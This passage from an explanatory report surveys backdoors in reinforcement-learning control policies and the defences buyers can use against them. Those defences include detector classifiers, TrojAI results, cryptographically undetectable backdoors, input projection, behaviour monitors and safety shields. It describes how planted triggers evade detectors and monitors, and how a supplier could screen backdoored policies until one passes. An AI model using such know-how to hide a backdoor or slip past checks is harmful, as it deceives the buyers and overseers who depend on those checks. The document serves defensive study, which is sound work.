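Each replacement in Humanoid takes about 2,000 simulated steps. The lane-keeping vehicle has 100 milliseconds per command, so it would need a simulator that runs 20,000 steps per second and produces a new camera image for each, which is far beyond a typical edge device. The network controller needed only 50 simulated steps and took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a good graphics card. Chen and colleagues argue that short simulations can tolerate some inaccuracy because they are used only to compare actions. Replanning starts only if the search before deployment found the trigger.

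### Classifiers that learn what a backdoored policy looks like

A different approach skips the search for a trigger and compares the supplied policy with many others. One version measures how sensitive each output of the network is to each input:

Jᵢₖ(s) = ∂fᵢ(s) / ∂sₖ

The Jacobian is the table of all derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂sₖ, where fᵢ is the score of action i and sₖ is the value of input k. For a policy that picks one of three actions from an image of 84 by 84 pixels, the table has 21,168 entries per image. A backdoor may leave a recognisable pattern, or signature, in the table, such as unusual sensitivity to a few pixels in one corner.

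The buyer needs a collection of policies for a similar task, some clean and some with known backdoors. A program runs each policy on the same observations, computes the Jacobians and condenses them into a short list of features. It then trains a classifier on these features to distinguish clean policies from backdoored ones, and applies it to the supplied policy. Universal Trojan signatures, a 2023 method, takes a similar approach. According to Chen and colleagues, it needs the policy's weights, clean data and a labelled set of clean and backdoored policies. Vyas and colleagues consider the effort of training it impractical.

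The signature could also be absent. InfrectroRL's switch is off on ordinary images and small changes don't turn it on, so it adds nothing to the Jacobian. A classifier that sees only ordinary observations would probably have to recognise the edit by its side effects, such as the missing contribution of the neurons the attacker took over.

### Results from the TrojAI programme

The largest tests of backdoor detectors for reinforcement learning come from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), evaluators trained 19,264 networks of many kinds, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams received some of these, built detectors, and submitted them for testing on networks the teams had never seen.

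Four rounds, totalling 1,912 networks, used reinforcement learning. In the first, LavaWorld, an agent has to cross a grid through the one safe gap in a line of lava. The trigger multiplied every number in the agent's observation by a constant and added another, a change that could never happen naturally. The other three rounds used the in-distribution triggers already described: the lava cross, the wall colours and the objects beside the robot car.

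Each detector's score is its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table covers the three later rounds.

| Task | Policies for building detectors | Policies in the test | Detectors included | Average AUC | Best team's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
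| Randomized LavaWorld | 222 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Colorful Memory | 48 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 | 0.981 |
| Safety Gymnasium (robot car) | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 | 0.999 |

These averages include only detectors with an AUC of at least about 0.85 and reasonably accurate probabilities, so they show what the better detectors could achieve, not what a buyer should expect from a typical one.

The teams also received dozens or hundreds of labelled policies for the same task, with the same kinds of network and backdoor as in the test. Buyers seldom have such a collection. A buyer of a lane-keeping policy would have to train one, which would require much of the expertise and computing time that the purchase was meant to save.

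In the robot-car task, detectors were right about 84% of the time for policies that succeeded in at least 98.5% of episodes, compared with 94% for less successful policies. Detectors were also less accurate on deeper networks than on shallow ones. In Colorful Memory, 12 of the 17 detectors missed the backdoor in one policy with a particular trigger pattern. A supplier who trains many backdoored policies could run published detectors on all of them and deliver one that passes.

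Reese and colleagues report that, across the whole programme, detectors often adapted too closely to one round and did worse on data from others. Statistical analysis of the weights worked well for small networks with plenty of examples for comparison, which fits many control policies, but it became less effective as networks grew. For large networks, reconstructing the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, but it took much more computing, which matters for driving models with billions of weights. Combining detectors from different teams usually helped on the test data, but less consistently on a second set of unseen networks.

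Some clean networks also caused false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts that worked much like triggers. Backdoors are presumably far rarer among real suppliers than in the TrojAI tests, so false alarms would outnumber real finds, as with file scanners. If one policy in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 50 clean policies for every backdoored one. A flag should therefore lead to closer investigation, because a buyer who rejects every flagged policy will mostly reject sound ones.

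Backdoors that work only some of the time may be harder to detect, and they can still be useful to an attacker targeting a large fleet. The evidence comes from language models. Reese and colleagues tested four detectors that had been perfect in one round, and when the triggers were less reliable, at least one of the four did no better than guessing. That test included only 12 backdoored models, and in another round the detectors performed almost as well with less reliable triggers.

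All these tests concern the delivered network. The buyer also has to allow for quantisation, which can defeat some detectors and activate dormant backdoors.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors would escape even a better detector than those that have failed so far. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this under standard assumptions from cryptography.

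They consider a classifier h that answers 1 or −1, such as a bank's program for approving loans. A dishonest trainer delivers a different classifier, h̃, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can take any input x and produce a slightly altered input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

A customer who knows which digits of the requested amount to change would then always get the loan. The backdoor is undetectable if every test D that runs in a reasonable time behaves almost identically on the two classifiers:

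| Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1] | ≈ 0

More exactly, the difference must shrink faster than one divided by any polynomial as the key gets longer.

The first construction works for any classifier and hides the backdoor from a buyer who can only query the model. The trainer adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in small details of the input, such as the last digits of its numbers. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants. Finding an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ would amount to forging a signature. Even someone who has seen examples of triggers can't make a new one without the key. This guarantee covers only queries, so a buyer with the weights might notice the extra check.

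The second construction also withstands inspection of the weights and training data, but it applies to far fewer networks. It uses a training method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer draws these numbers in a special way and otherwise trains honestly. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem about high-dimensional grids that cryptographers believe is infeasible. A similar construction covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights, and its security relies on a different problem that researchers also believe is hard.

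The proofs concern classifiers, not control policies. The query-only result should also apply to a policy that picks from a short list of actions, because such a policy also maps an input to one of a few answers. The stronger result doesn't cover a typical DRL policy, because PPO trains every layer. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a detector that examines the weights of ordinary policies, although an attack can work without a proof that covers them.

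The signature backdoor would also be difficult to use on a road, because camera noise would destroy a signature hidden in the smallest details of an image. The attacker would have to change the data between the camera and the policy, or find a way to encode the signature in something more robust, such as the timing of another car's movements.

A buyer therefore cannot rule out a backdoor through queries alone, however many they make. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk. Testing is still worthwhile, because the theorem shows that undetectable backdoors exist, not that attackers use them. Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors planted through poisoned data to usually leave detectable traces, and the TrojAI results fit that view.

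### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a buyer may try to make any backdoor harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues examined three ways to do so.

The buyer could demand a mathematical proof that the supplier followed an agreed training procedure. The second construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so the buyer would also have to supply those numbers or check how the supplier generated them. Such proofs take far more computing than the training itself. They also make sense only if the supplier is just renting out computers, because a buyer who pays for the supplier's expertise has no agreed procedure to check.

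Further training is easier but can fail completely. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build signature backdoors that survive it.

The last option is to add random noise to each input and combine the outputs. For the lane-keeping policy, the buyer could feed 20 noisy copies of every image to the network and average the steering commands. This should work well against the most fragile form of InfrectroRL, where an error of 0.02 in each trigger pixel is enough to stop the backdoor from activating. But the noise has to be larger than the trigger's changes to the input, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can choose a stronger trigger. Enough noise to stop every trigger might also make the vehicle drive badly.

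*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and others, proves that a backdoor can be removed without being detected when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. For example, if the correct answer is a linear function f of the input, with no constant term, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. Instead of querying the model at x, the buyer can pick r at random, query at x + r and r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each query looks random, so a trigger in x is unlikely to survive in either. Steering from camera images follows no such pattern, so the result doesn't yet help with driving policies.

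In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can plant a backdoor only by labelling training examples as triggered or normal. The training then has to learn the rule that separates them. Anyone with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises the triggers. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for a buyer with that many labelled examples to learn.

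Kaneko confirmed this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule depended on a single position in the text, and both did no better than chance when it depended on a fully random key. The argument does not cover Goldwasser's backdoors, because the attacker plants them through the weights or the random numbers, and a supplier of control policies can do the same. It is also unclear how far the argument applies to tampered rewards in a simulator, where the training data depend on what the policy does.

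The result covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. It also assumes that the buyer has labelled examples of the trigger. Buyers normally have none before deployment, but an operator that stores its vehicles' sensor data may be able to collect some after an incident.

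## Guarding a supplied policy while it runs

A buyer who can't rule out a backdoor can still limit what it does on the road. Some defences clean the observations before the policy receives them, some watch for unusual behaviour, and some check each command before the vehicle carries it out. Unlike robust training, these defences leave the policy's weights unchanged, and unlike Plan2Cleanse's replanning, they don't require anyone to have found the trigger. Checksums can't detect a supplied backdoor, because it is already in the weights from which the supplier computes them.

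### Cleaning the observations

Many of the numbers a policy receives are related. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and two wheel-speed sensors nearly agree. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, built a defence on this. The buyer records observations in a place without triggers and calculates the directions in which they normally vary, which together form the "safe subspace". During operation, a program removes everything outside it:

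ŝ = μ + UUᵀ(s − μ)

Here s is the observation, μ is the average clean observation, and the columns of U are the safe directions.

Suppose two wheel-speed sensors always rise and fall together, and both should now read 10. If a trigger changes the readings to 12 and 8, the projection restores both to 10. If the trigger changes both to 12, the projection leaves them unchanged, because the vehicle could be travelling at that speed.

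Bharti and colleagues prove that the policy then performs almost as well as an optimal one, even when an attacker uses the trigger. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, give the largest possible loss of return as

[ L / (1 − γ)² ] √(Σλ) + ε

L measures how quickly the policy's output changes with its input, Σλ is the variance of clean observations in the discarded directions, and ε is the error from estimating the subspace with limited data. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the fraction equals 10,000 × L and the maximum return is 100, so the guarantee is useful only if L√(Σλ) is well below 0.01.

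The amount of clean data the theorem requires grows with D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), where D is the number of inputs. For an image of 84 by 84 pixels and an error of 10 points, that is about seven billion observations, ignoring constant factors, which is far more than experiments have used.

The proof also assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) tests a trigger that lies at least partly inside it. In Breakout, where the player knocks tiles out of a wall, the trigger was a single missing tile that the game's rules would practically never produce. With 32,768 clean samples, the projection removed a different trigger, a white square in the corner, but left the gap in the wall, and that trigger still worked.

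Uddin and colleagues measured how much of a trigger has to lie outside the directions that the defence keeps. Their policies manage a mobile network using 160 measurements, which the defence projects onto 20 directions. When the researchers confined the triggers to the discarded directions, the projection restored all the return lost to four kinds of attack. They then lifted this restriction.

| Attack | Part of the trigger outside the safe subspace | Lost return recovered |
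|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% |

An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean observations, recovered 95% to 100% in the same four cases. But the task was easy to defend because the policy had only two actions, one normal and one harmful. A defence that made the policy ignore its input and always choose the normal action would have passed.

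A steering policy needs most of the information in its input, and projection can damage that information. In the *BehaviorGuard* experiments, with no trigger present, projection cut the average return from 445 to 212 in Breakout and from 722 to 282 in Space Invaders. Bharti and colleagues had reported good results in two Atari games, so the settings may matter a lot. Even a perfect projection would not remove a trigger such as a car ahead braking twice, because cars often brake in ordinary traffic.

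### Watching the neurons

A trigger that looks ordinary in the image may still cause unusual activity inside the network. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis tested this in LavaWorld with the cross of lava squares as the trigger. Their monitor is simple:

1. It records the outputs of 64 neurons over 10,000 episodes without triggers.
2. For each neuron, it stores the values that cut off the lowest 2% and the highest 2% of outputs.
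3. During operation, it counts how many outputs fall outside these limits.
4. If the count in an episode exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm.

The best version caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of those without. However, the researchers used triggered episodes to choose among nine sets of limits and 80 thresholds. A buyer has no such episodes and would have to guess which settings to use. The test also covered only one backdoored policy.

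If each drive counts as an episode, a fleet of 300 delivery vehicles each making 30 drives a day would produce 270 false alarms daily. Because the monitor evaluates whole episodes, a vehicle may also have run off the road before the alarm is raised.

This kind of monitor might work well against InfrectroRL, because any positive output from InfrectroRL's switch neurons would be outside the normal range. The monitor would have to track at least one of those neurons, and nobody seems to have tried this.

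### BehaviorGuard's drift score

BehaviorGuard ignores the input and the neurons and looks only at the probabilities the policy gives to its actions. At each step it calculates a behavioural drift score:

BDS = ½ Σ ( (pₖ − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε) )²

The sum runs over the actions. pₖ is the current probability of action k, μₖ and σₖ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

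The table applies this to a lane-keeping policy with three actions. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Left | Straight | Right | BDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mean (standard deviation) | 0.10 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.10 (0.05) | – |
| Straight road | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Trigger in view | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 155 |
| Sharp left bend | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 88 |

Both the trigger and the bend stand out. The formula does not account for what the camera shows, so a correct response to a rare situation, such as the bend, can score almost as high as an attack.

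To judge a whole run, BehaviorGuard combines the average BDS with a tail statistic, the share of steps whose scores would be rare in clean runs. A score counts as rare if its estimated frequency in clean runs is below a limit set so that 5% of clean steps fall under it. BehaviorGuard converts both numbers to standard deviations above their clean averages, adds them and divides by √2. A run that is 1 standard deviation high on the average and 3 on the tail gets (1 + 3)/√2, or about 2.8. The alarm threshold is the value that 95% of clean runs stay below, so about one clean run in 20 raises a false alarm. In the fleet of 300 vehicles, that would mean 450 false alarms a day.

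A separate rule lets the program start replacing actions once the BDS exceeds its own 95% limit on five steps in a row. On each suspect step, the program then has a 50% chance of replacing the policy's action with a reference action, the most common one at that step number in clean runs. When the step count passes the end of the reference list, the program returns to the start of the list.

The experiments covered four Atari games with TrojDRL backdoors, three two-player contests with BackdooRL and one cooperative setting. The table shows average returns in the Atari games over 1,000 episodes. All columns after the second show results with the trigger present.

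| Game | No trigger | No defence | Projection | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 221 | 404 | 571 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 429 | 653 | 952 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 825 | 1,631 | – | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | – | – | 17.9 | 18.2 |

BehaviorGuard's advantage was clearer when the backdoor was trained with limited rewards, the setting Q-Incept was designed for. It recovered all of the lost return, compared with 72% for SHINE and 64% for BIRD. In the two-player contests, the drift score and tail statistic alone caught only 45% to 52% of triggered runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Adding a third measure, which tracks how fast the distribution of scores changes, raised this to between 88% and 92%.

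In three of the four Atari games, the guarded policy scored higher with the trigger present than the unguarded policy did without it. Scores varied widely between episodes, so this may be chance. It may also mean that almost any interruption helps a policy that is stuck on one bad action. The paper doesn't compare the reference actions with random replacements, which would show how much the reference actions contribute.

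### Whose behaviour counts as normal?

All of these methods need clean reference data. If BehaviorGuard's averages come from a separately trained clean policy, the buyer already has a policy it can trust and hardly needs the supplied one. If they come from running the supplied policy where no trigger is present, the guard can detect a sudden change but not a bias that was always there.

The second option is the realistic one, and the buyer should make the recordings itself, because a supplier could include the trigger in them. When Uddin and colleagues estimated their safe subspace from data in which 10% of the observations contained the trigger, recovery from the BadRL attack fell from 99.9% to 0%. The recordings also have to cover rain, night, tunnels and roadworks, or the guard will raise false alarms in those conditions. The buyer must repeat the work after every policy update.

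Reference actions indexed by time suit Atari games, where episodes start in much the same way, but not driving. If the delivery vehicle waits ten seconds longer than usual at a traffic light, every later reference action is meant for a place 100 steps further along the route than the vehicle is. The guard might then replace a malicious left turn with a right turn meant for a bend the vehicle hasn't reached.

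The guard may also act too late. At ten commands per second, the fifth suspect step, which activates the replacement, comes 0.4 seconds after the first. A vehicle five degrees off course at 50 km/h crosses the line after about 0.7 seconds, and for much of the remaining time the guard lets the bad action through on every second step. A trigger that lasts only four steps would never activate the replacement. The published test did not include attackers who adapt to the guard, and the paper lists continuous actions such as steering angles as future work.

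*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) avoids part of the problem by evaluating each action together with the situation. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model, trained on clean runs. The model's uncertainty rises when a combination of observation and action is unlike any in those runs, so a hard left in a left bend need not look suspicious. The method doesn't need the policy's weights. When the researchers put the backdoor in an ordinary "if" statement next to the policy, the method still detected it with an average AUC of about 0.87, while several older detectors did no better than guessing.

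PolicyGuard needed 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 steps, which is up to 111 hours of driving at ten steps per second. Against Q-Incept, it detected 75% to 80% of the triggered steps and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. For the lane-keeping vehicle, that would be about one false alarm per second, too many to let an alarm stop the vehicle. Guo and Huang also tested an attacker who picks malicious actions that the model classifies as normal. In two games, the backdoor either failed to form or noticeably weakened the policy's ordinary play.

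### Letting a simple controller take over

Unlike a detector, which has to determine whether the policy is behaving strangely, a safety layer checks only whether the next command is dangerous. It can do this without identifying the cause, which could be a backdoor, a flipped bit or an unintentional error.

Fixed limits are the simplest guard. The buyer can cap the steering rate, speed and acceleration with a few lines of code. But a command that is safe in the middle of the lane can be dangerous at its edge, so fixed limits either allow some dangerous commands or block some safe ones.

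A shield takes the situation into account. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three designs that rely on a backup controller, a simple program that can bring the vehicle into a safe state. In model predictive shielding, the layer repeats these steps for every command:

1. It predicts where the vehicle will be after one more command from the policy.
2. From there, it simulates the backup controller until the vehicle reaches a safe final state, such as standing still in its lane.
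3. If the whole predicted path is safe, the vehicle carries out the policy's command. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

Every command that passes the check leaves the vehicle with a tested way to reach safety. A vehicle that starts with one therefore always has one, whatever the policy does.

The lane-keeping vehicle has 0.85 metres to spare on each side of its lane. Suppose it travels at 50 km/h, and fixed limits keep its turning to at most 10 degrees per second. The backup controller straightens the vehicle at the same rate and then brakes. A trigger then makes the policy steer left as hard as it can.

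| Time spent turning left | Heading | Sideways distance so far | Final distance if the backup takes over | Does the layer allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 3° | 0.11 m | 0.22 m | Yes |
| 0.5 seconds | 5° | 0.30 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| 0.6 seconds | 6° | 0.44 m | 0.87 m | No |

The layer took over after half a second, and the vehicle straightened out with 24 centimetres left. The layer needed no clean recordings or knowledge of the trigger.

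That result depends on the layer's model of the vehicle. If the steering takes 0.2 seconds to respond and the vehicle holds its heading until then, it drifts another 0.24 metres and almost touches the line. On ice, the backup controller could be too weak. The layer also needs the lane's position. If this comes from the supplier's own image network, the trigger might cause errors in both the policy and the layer, so the layer needs a separate lane detector or an accurate map and vehicle position.

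A safe final state isn't always available. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) treats a stop as safe for its simulated car, but a delivery vehicle that stops on a level crossing is in danger. The shield in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) applies only inside a certified region. When the system leaves that region, the experiment ends or restarts, which isn't possible for a vehicle on the road.

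Shields also tend to be overcautious because they test whether the backup controller could keep the system safe, rather than whether the policy would. In one test in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the shield kept a simulated hopping robot safe but intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled it.

Kim and colleagues show that the gatekeeper design intervenes less. It looks for the longest time the vehicle can follow the policy before the backup must take over, and may then let the policy run for a while without a new check. This suits a policy without a backdoor, but if there is one, gatekeeper's prediction can be wrong as soon as a trigger appears. A buyer who distrusts the supplier should therefore check every command the policy actually issues, even if that means more interventions.

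### Harm within the limits

A lane-keeping shield will not catch a policy that stays in its lane but fails to brake for a child. The buyer can add a rule about obstacles, but the shield then needs its own way to detect them, and it starts to duplicate the work the buyer bought the policy to do.

Hard braking is more difficult to restrict because it is sometimes the only correct action, so the layer has to permit it. A backdoor could make the vehicle brake hard when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind, without violating any limit on steering, speed or lane position. Sudden braking was one of the target actions in the attack that used two passing cars as the trigger. A rule about the distance to the vehicle behind would help, but it could also forbid braking when there is a child in front.

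An attacker can exploit the guard layer itself. If a sticker makes the policy steer left and the backup controller responds by stopping, a few stickers can halt a fleet in the middle of the road. This is much better than the vehicles driving off the road, but the attack still disrupts the fleet.

### A test on a walking robot

*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) puts a safety filter around a reinforcement learning policy on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The policy turns desired foot positions into joint movements. Before the robot steps, the filter simulates the next five footsteps with a full physics model. If it predicts a collision, it tries 512 variations of the plan in each of three rounds and gives the policy safer foot positions.

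The researchers left the policy's weights unchanged and tested the filter in simulation and on the real robot, among objects the robot must not step on, such as packages and cables. They report far fewer collisions with the filter than without it. In simulation, the filter also beat two others that treated the robot as a simple vehicle.

However, the policy had no backdoor, and the filter relies on this because it predicts collisions by running the policy in the simulator. If a trigger appears only in the real world, the simulated policy will step where it should while the deployed policy does something else. The filter also needs to know the position and shape of every obstacle in advance.

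None of the detectors above has been tested against a backdoored policy running on a physical machine. Guo and Huang list the gap between simulation and reality as a limitation, and their detector became much less accurate when they added strong random noise to the observations.

### What a guard costs to run

The storage and work in this table are estimates from the published designs, except for the last row, which refers to the example above.

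| Guard | Measured running cost | Storage and work per command | Suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, 160 inputs | None reported | 3,200 numbers, 6,400 multiplications | Microcontroller |
| Projection, Atari images | 77 minutes for 1,000 episodes, against 14 unguarded | Up to 2.3 gigabytes and 1.1 billion multiplications | Large GPU |
| Neuron monitor | None reported | 128 limits, 128 comparisons | Microcontroller, if its software can read the neurons |
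| BehaviorGuard | 16 minutes for 1,000 episodes, against 14 unguarded | A few numbers per action and a list of reference actions | Microcontroller |
| PolicyGuard | About 9% faster than SHINE | A recurrent network run on 64 or more possible futures | GPU |
| Shield-Loco | Three plans per second on an RTX 3090 | About 1,500 physics simulations per plan | Large GPU |
| Lane check with backup | Not measured | A few formulas | Microcontroller |

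The timings for projection on Atari images and for BehaviorGuard come from an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop card. On that card, BehaviorGuard took 19 minutes to calibrate and then added 18% to the running time. The large figure for image projection assumes four stacked images, or 28,224 inputs, and the 20,000 safe directions that Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis used to preserve the policy's performance. The projection matrix would then be more than 500 times the size of the lane-keeping policy.

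None of these studies reports power use or measurements on an edge device. An RTX 3090 can draw about 350 watts, several times what most embedded GPU boards use, so a robot can't easily carry the computer from the Shield-Loco experiments. Shirwatkar and colleagues reduce the computation by running the filter three times a second while the policy runs 50 times a second. That may be enough for a walking robot, but a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres between runs of the filter.

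The lane check needs the least computation of the guards in the table and is also the easiest to isolate. It can run on its own microcontroller, between the main computer and the steering motor. An attacker who takes over the GPU's memory could then change the policy's commands but not the program that checks them.

### Introducing a new policy gradually

Guards are easier to set up if the buyer introduces the policy in stages. In shadow running, the new policy receives live camera images while the old one drives, and the computer records the new policy's commands without carrying them out. This exposes the new policy to real weather and traffic without adding risk. It also provides recordings for setting up the guards and shows how often they would have raised an alarm.

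Shadow running cannot show where the new policy's own actions would lead, because the old policy determines what the camera sees. If the new policy would have drifted towards the kerb, the recordings do not show whether it would have recovered. Large disagreements are still worth investigating, particularly if the two policies come from different suppliers and are unlikely to share a backdoor.

In a limited rollout, the new policy then drives a few vehicles. Suppose ten vehicles each make 30 drives a day for two weeks without an incident. After these 4,200 drives, the buyer can be 95% confident that the incident rate is below about 3 in 4,200. At that rate, the full fleet of 300 vehicles, which makes 9,000 drives a day, could still have up to about six incidents daily. The buyer therefore has to enlarge the rollout in several steps and set an incident limit for each one in advance.

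This arithmetic applies only to accidents and to triggers that appear by chance, because an attacker who controls the trigger can wait until all 300 vehicles have the new policy. Gradual rollout still gives the buyer time to collect data and find the backdoor by other means while the attacker waits.

Rollback means returning to the previous policy when something goes wrong. The vehicle needs to keep the old file, already converted for its chip, and its guard settings. For the lane-keeping policy, this takes about one extra megabyte. Many devices block older software to prevent attackers from reinstalling versions with known flaws, so the operator may have to sign the old policy again as a new release. The switch should happen while the vehicle is parked.

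If both versions came from the same supplier, the old one may contain the same backdoor. An operator that suspects this should keep the vehicles parked until it has a policy from another source. Before changing anything, it should save the sensor recordings from the incident, which may be its only examples of the trigger.
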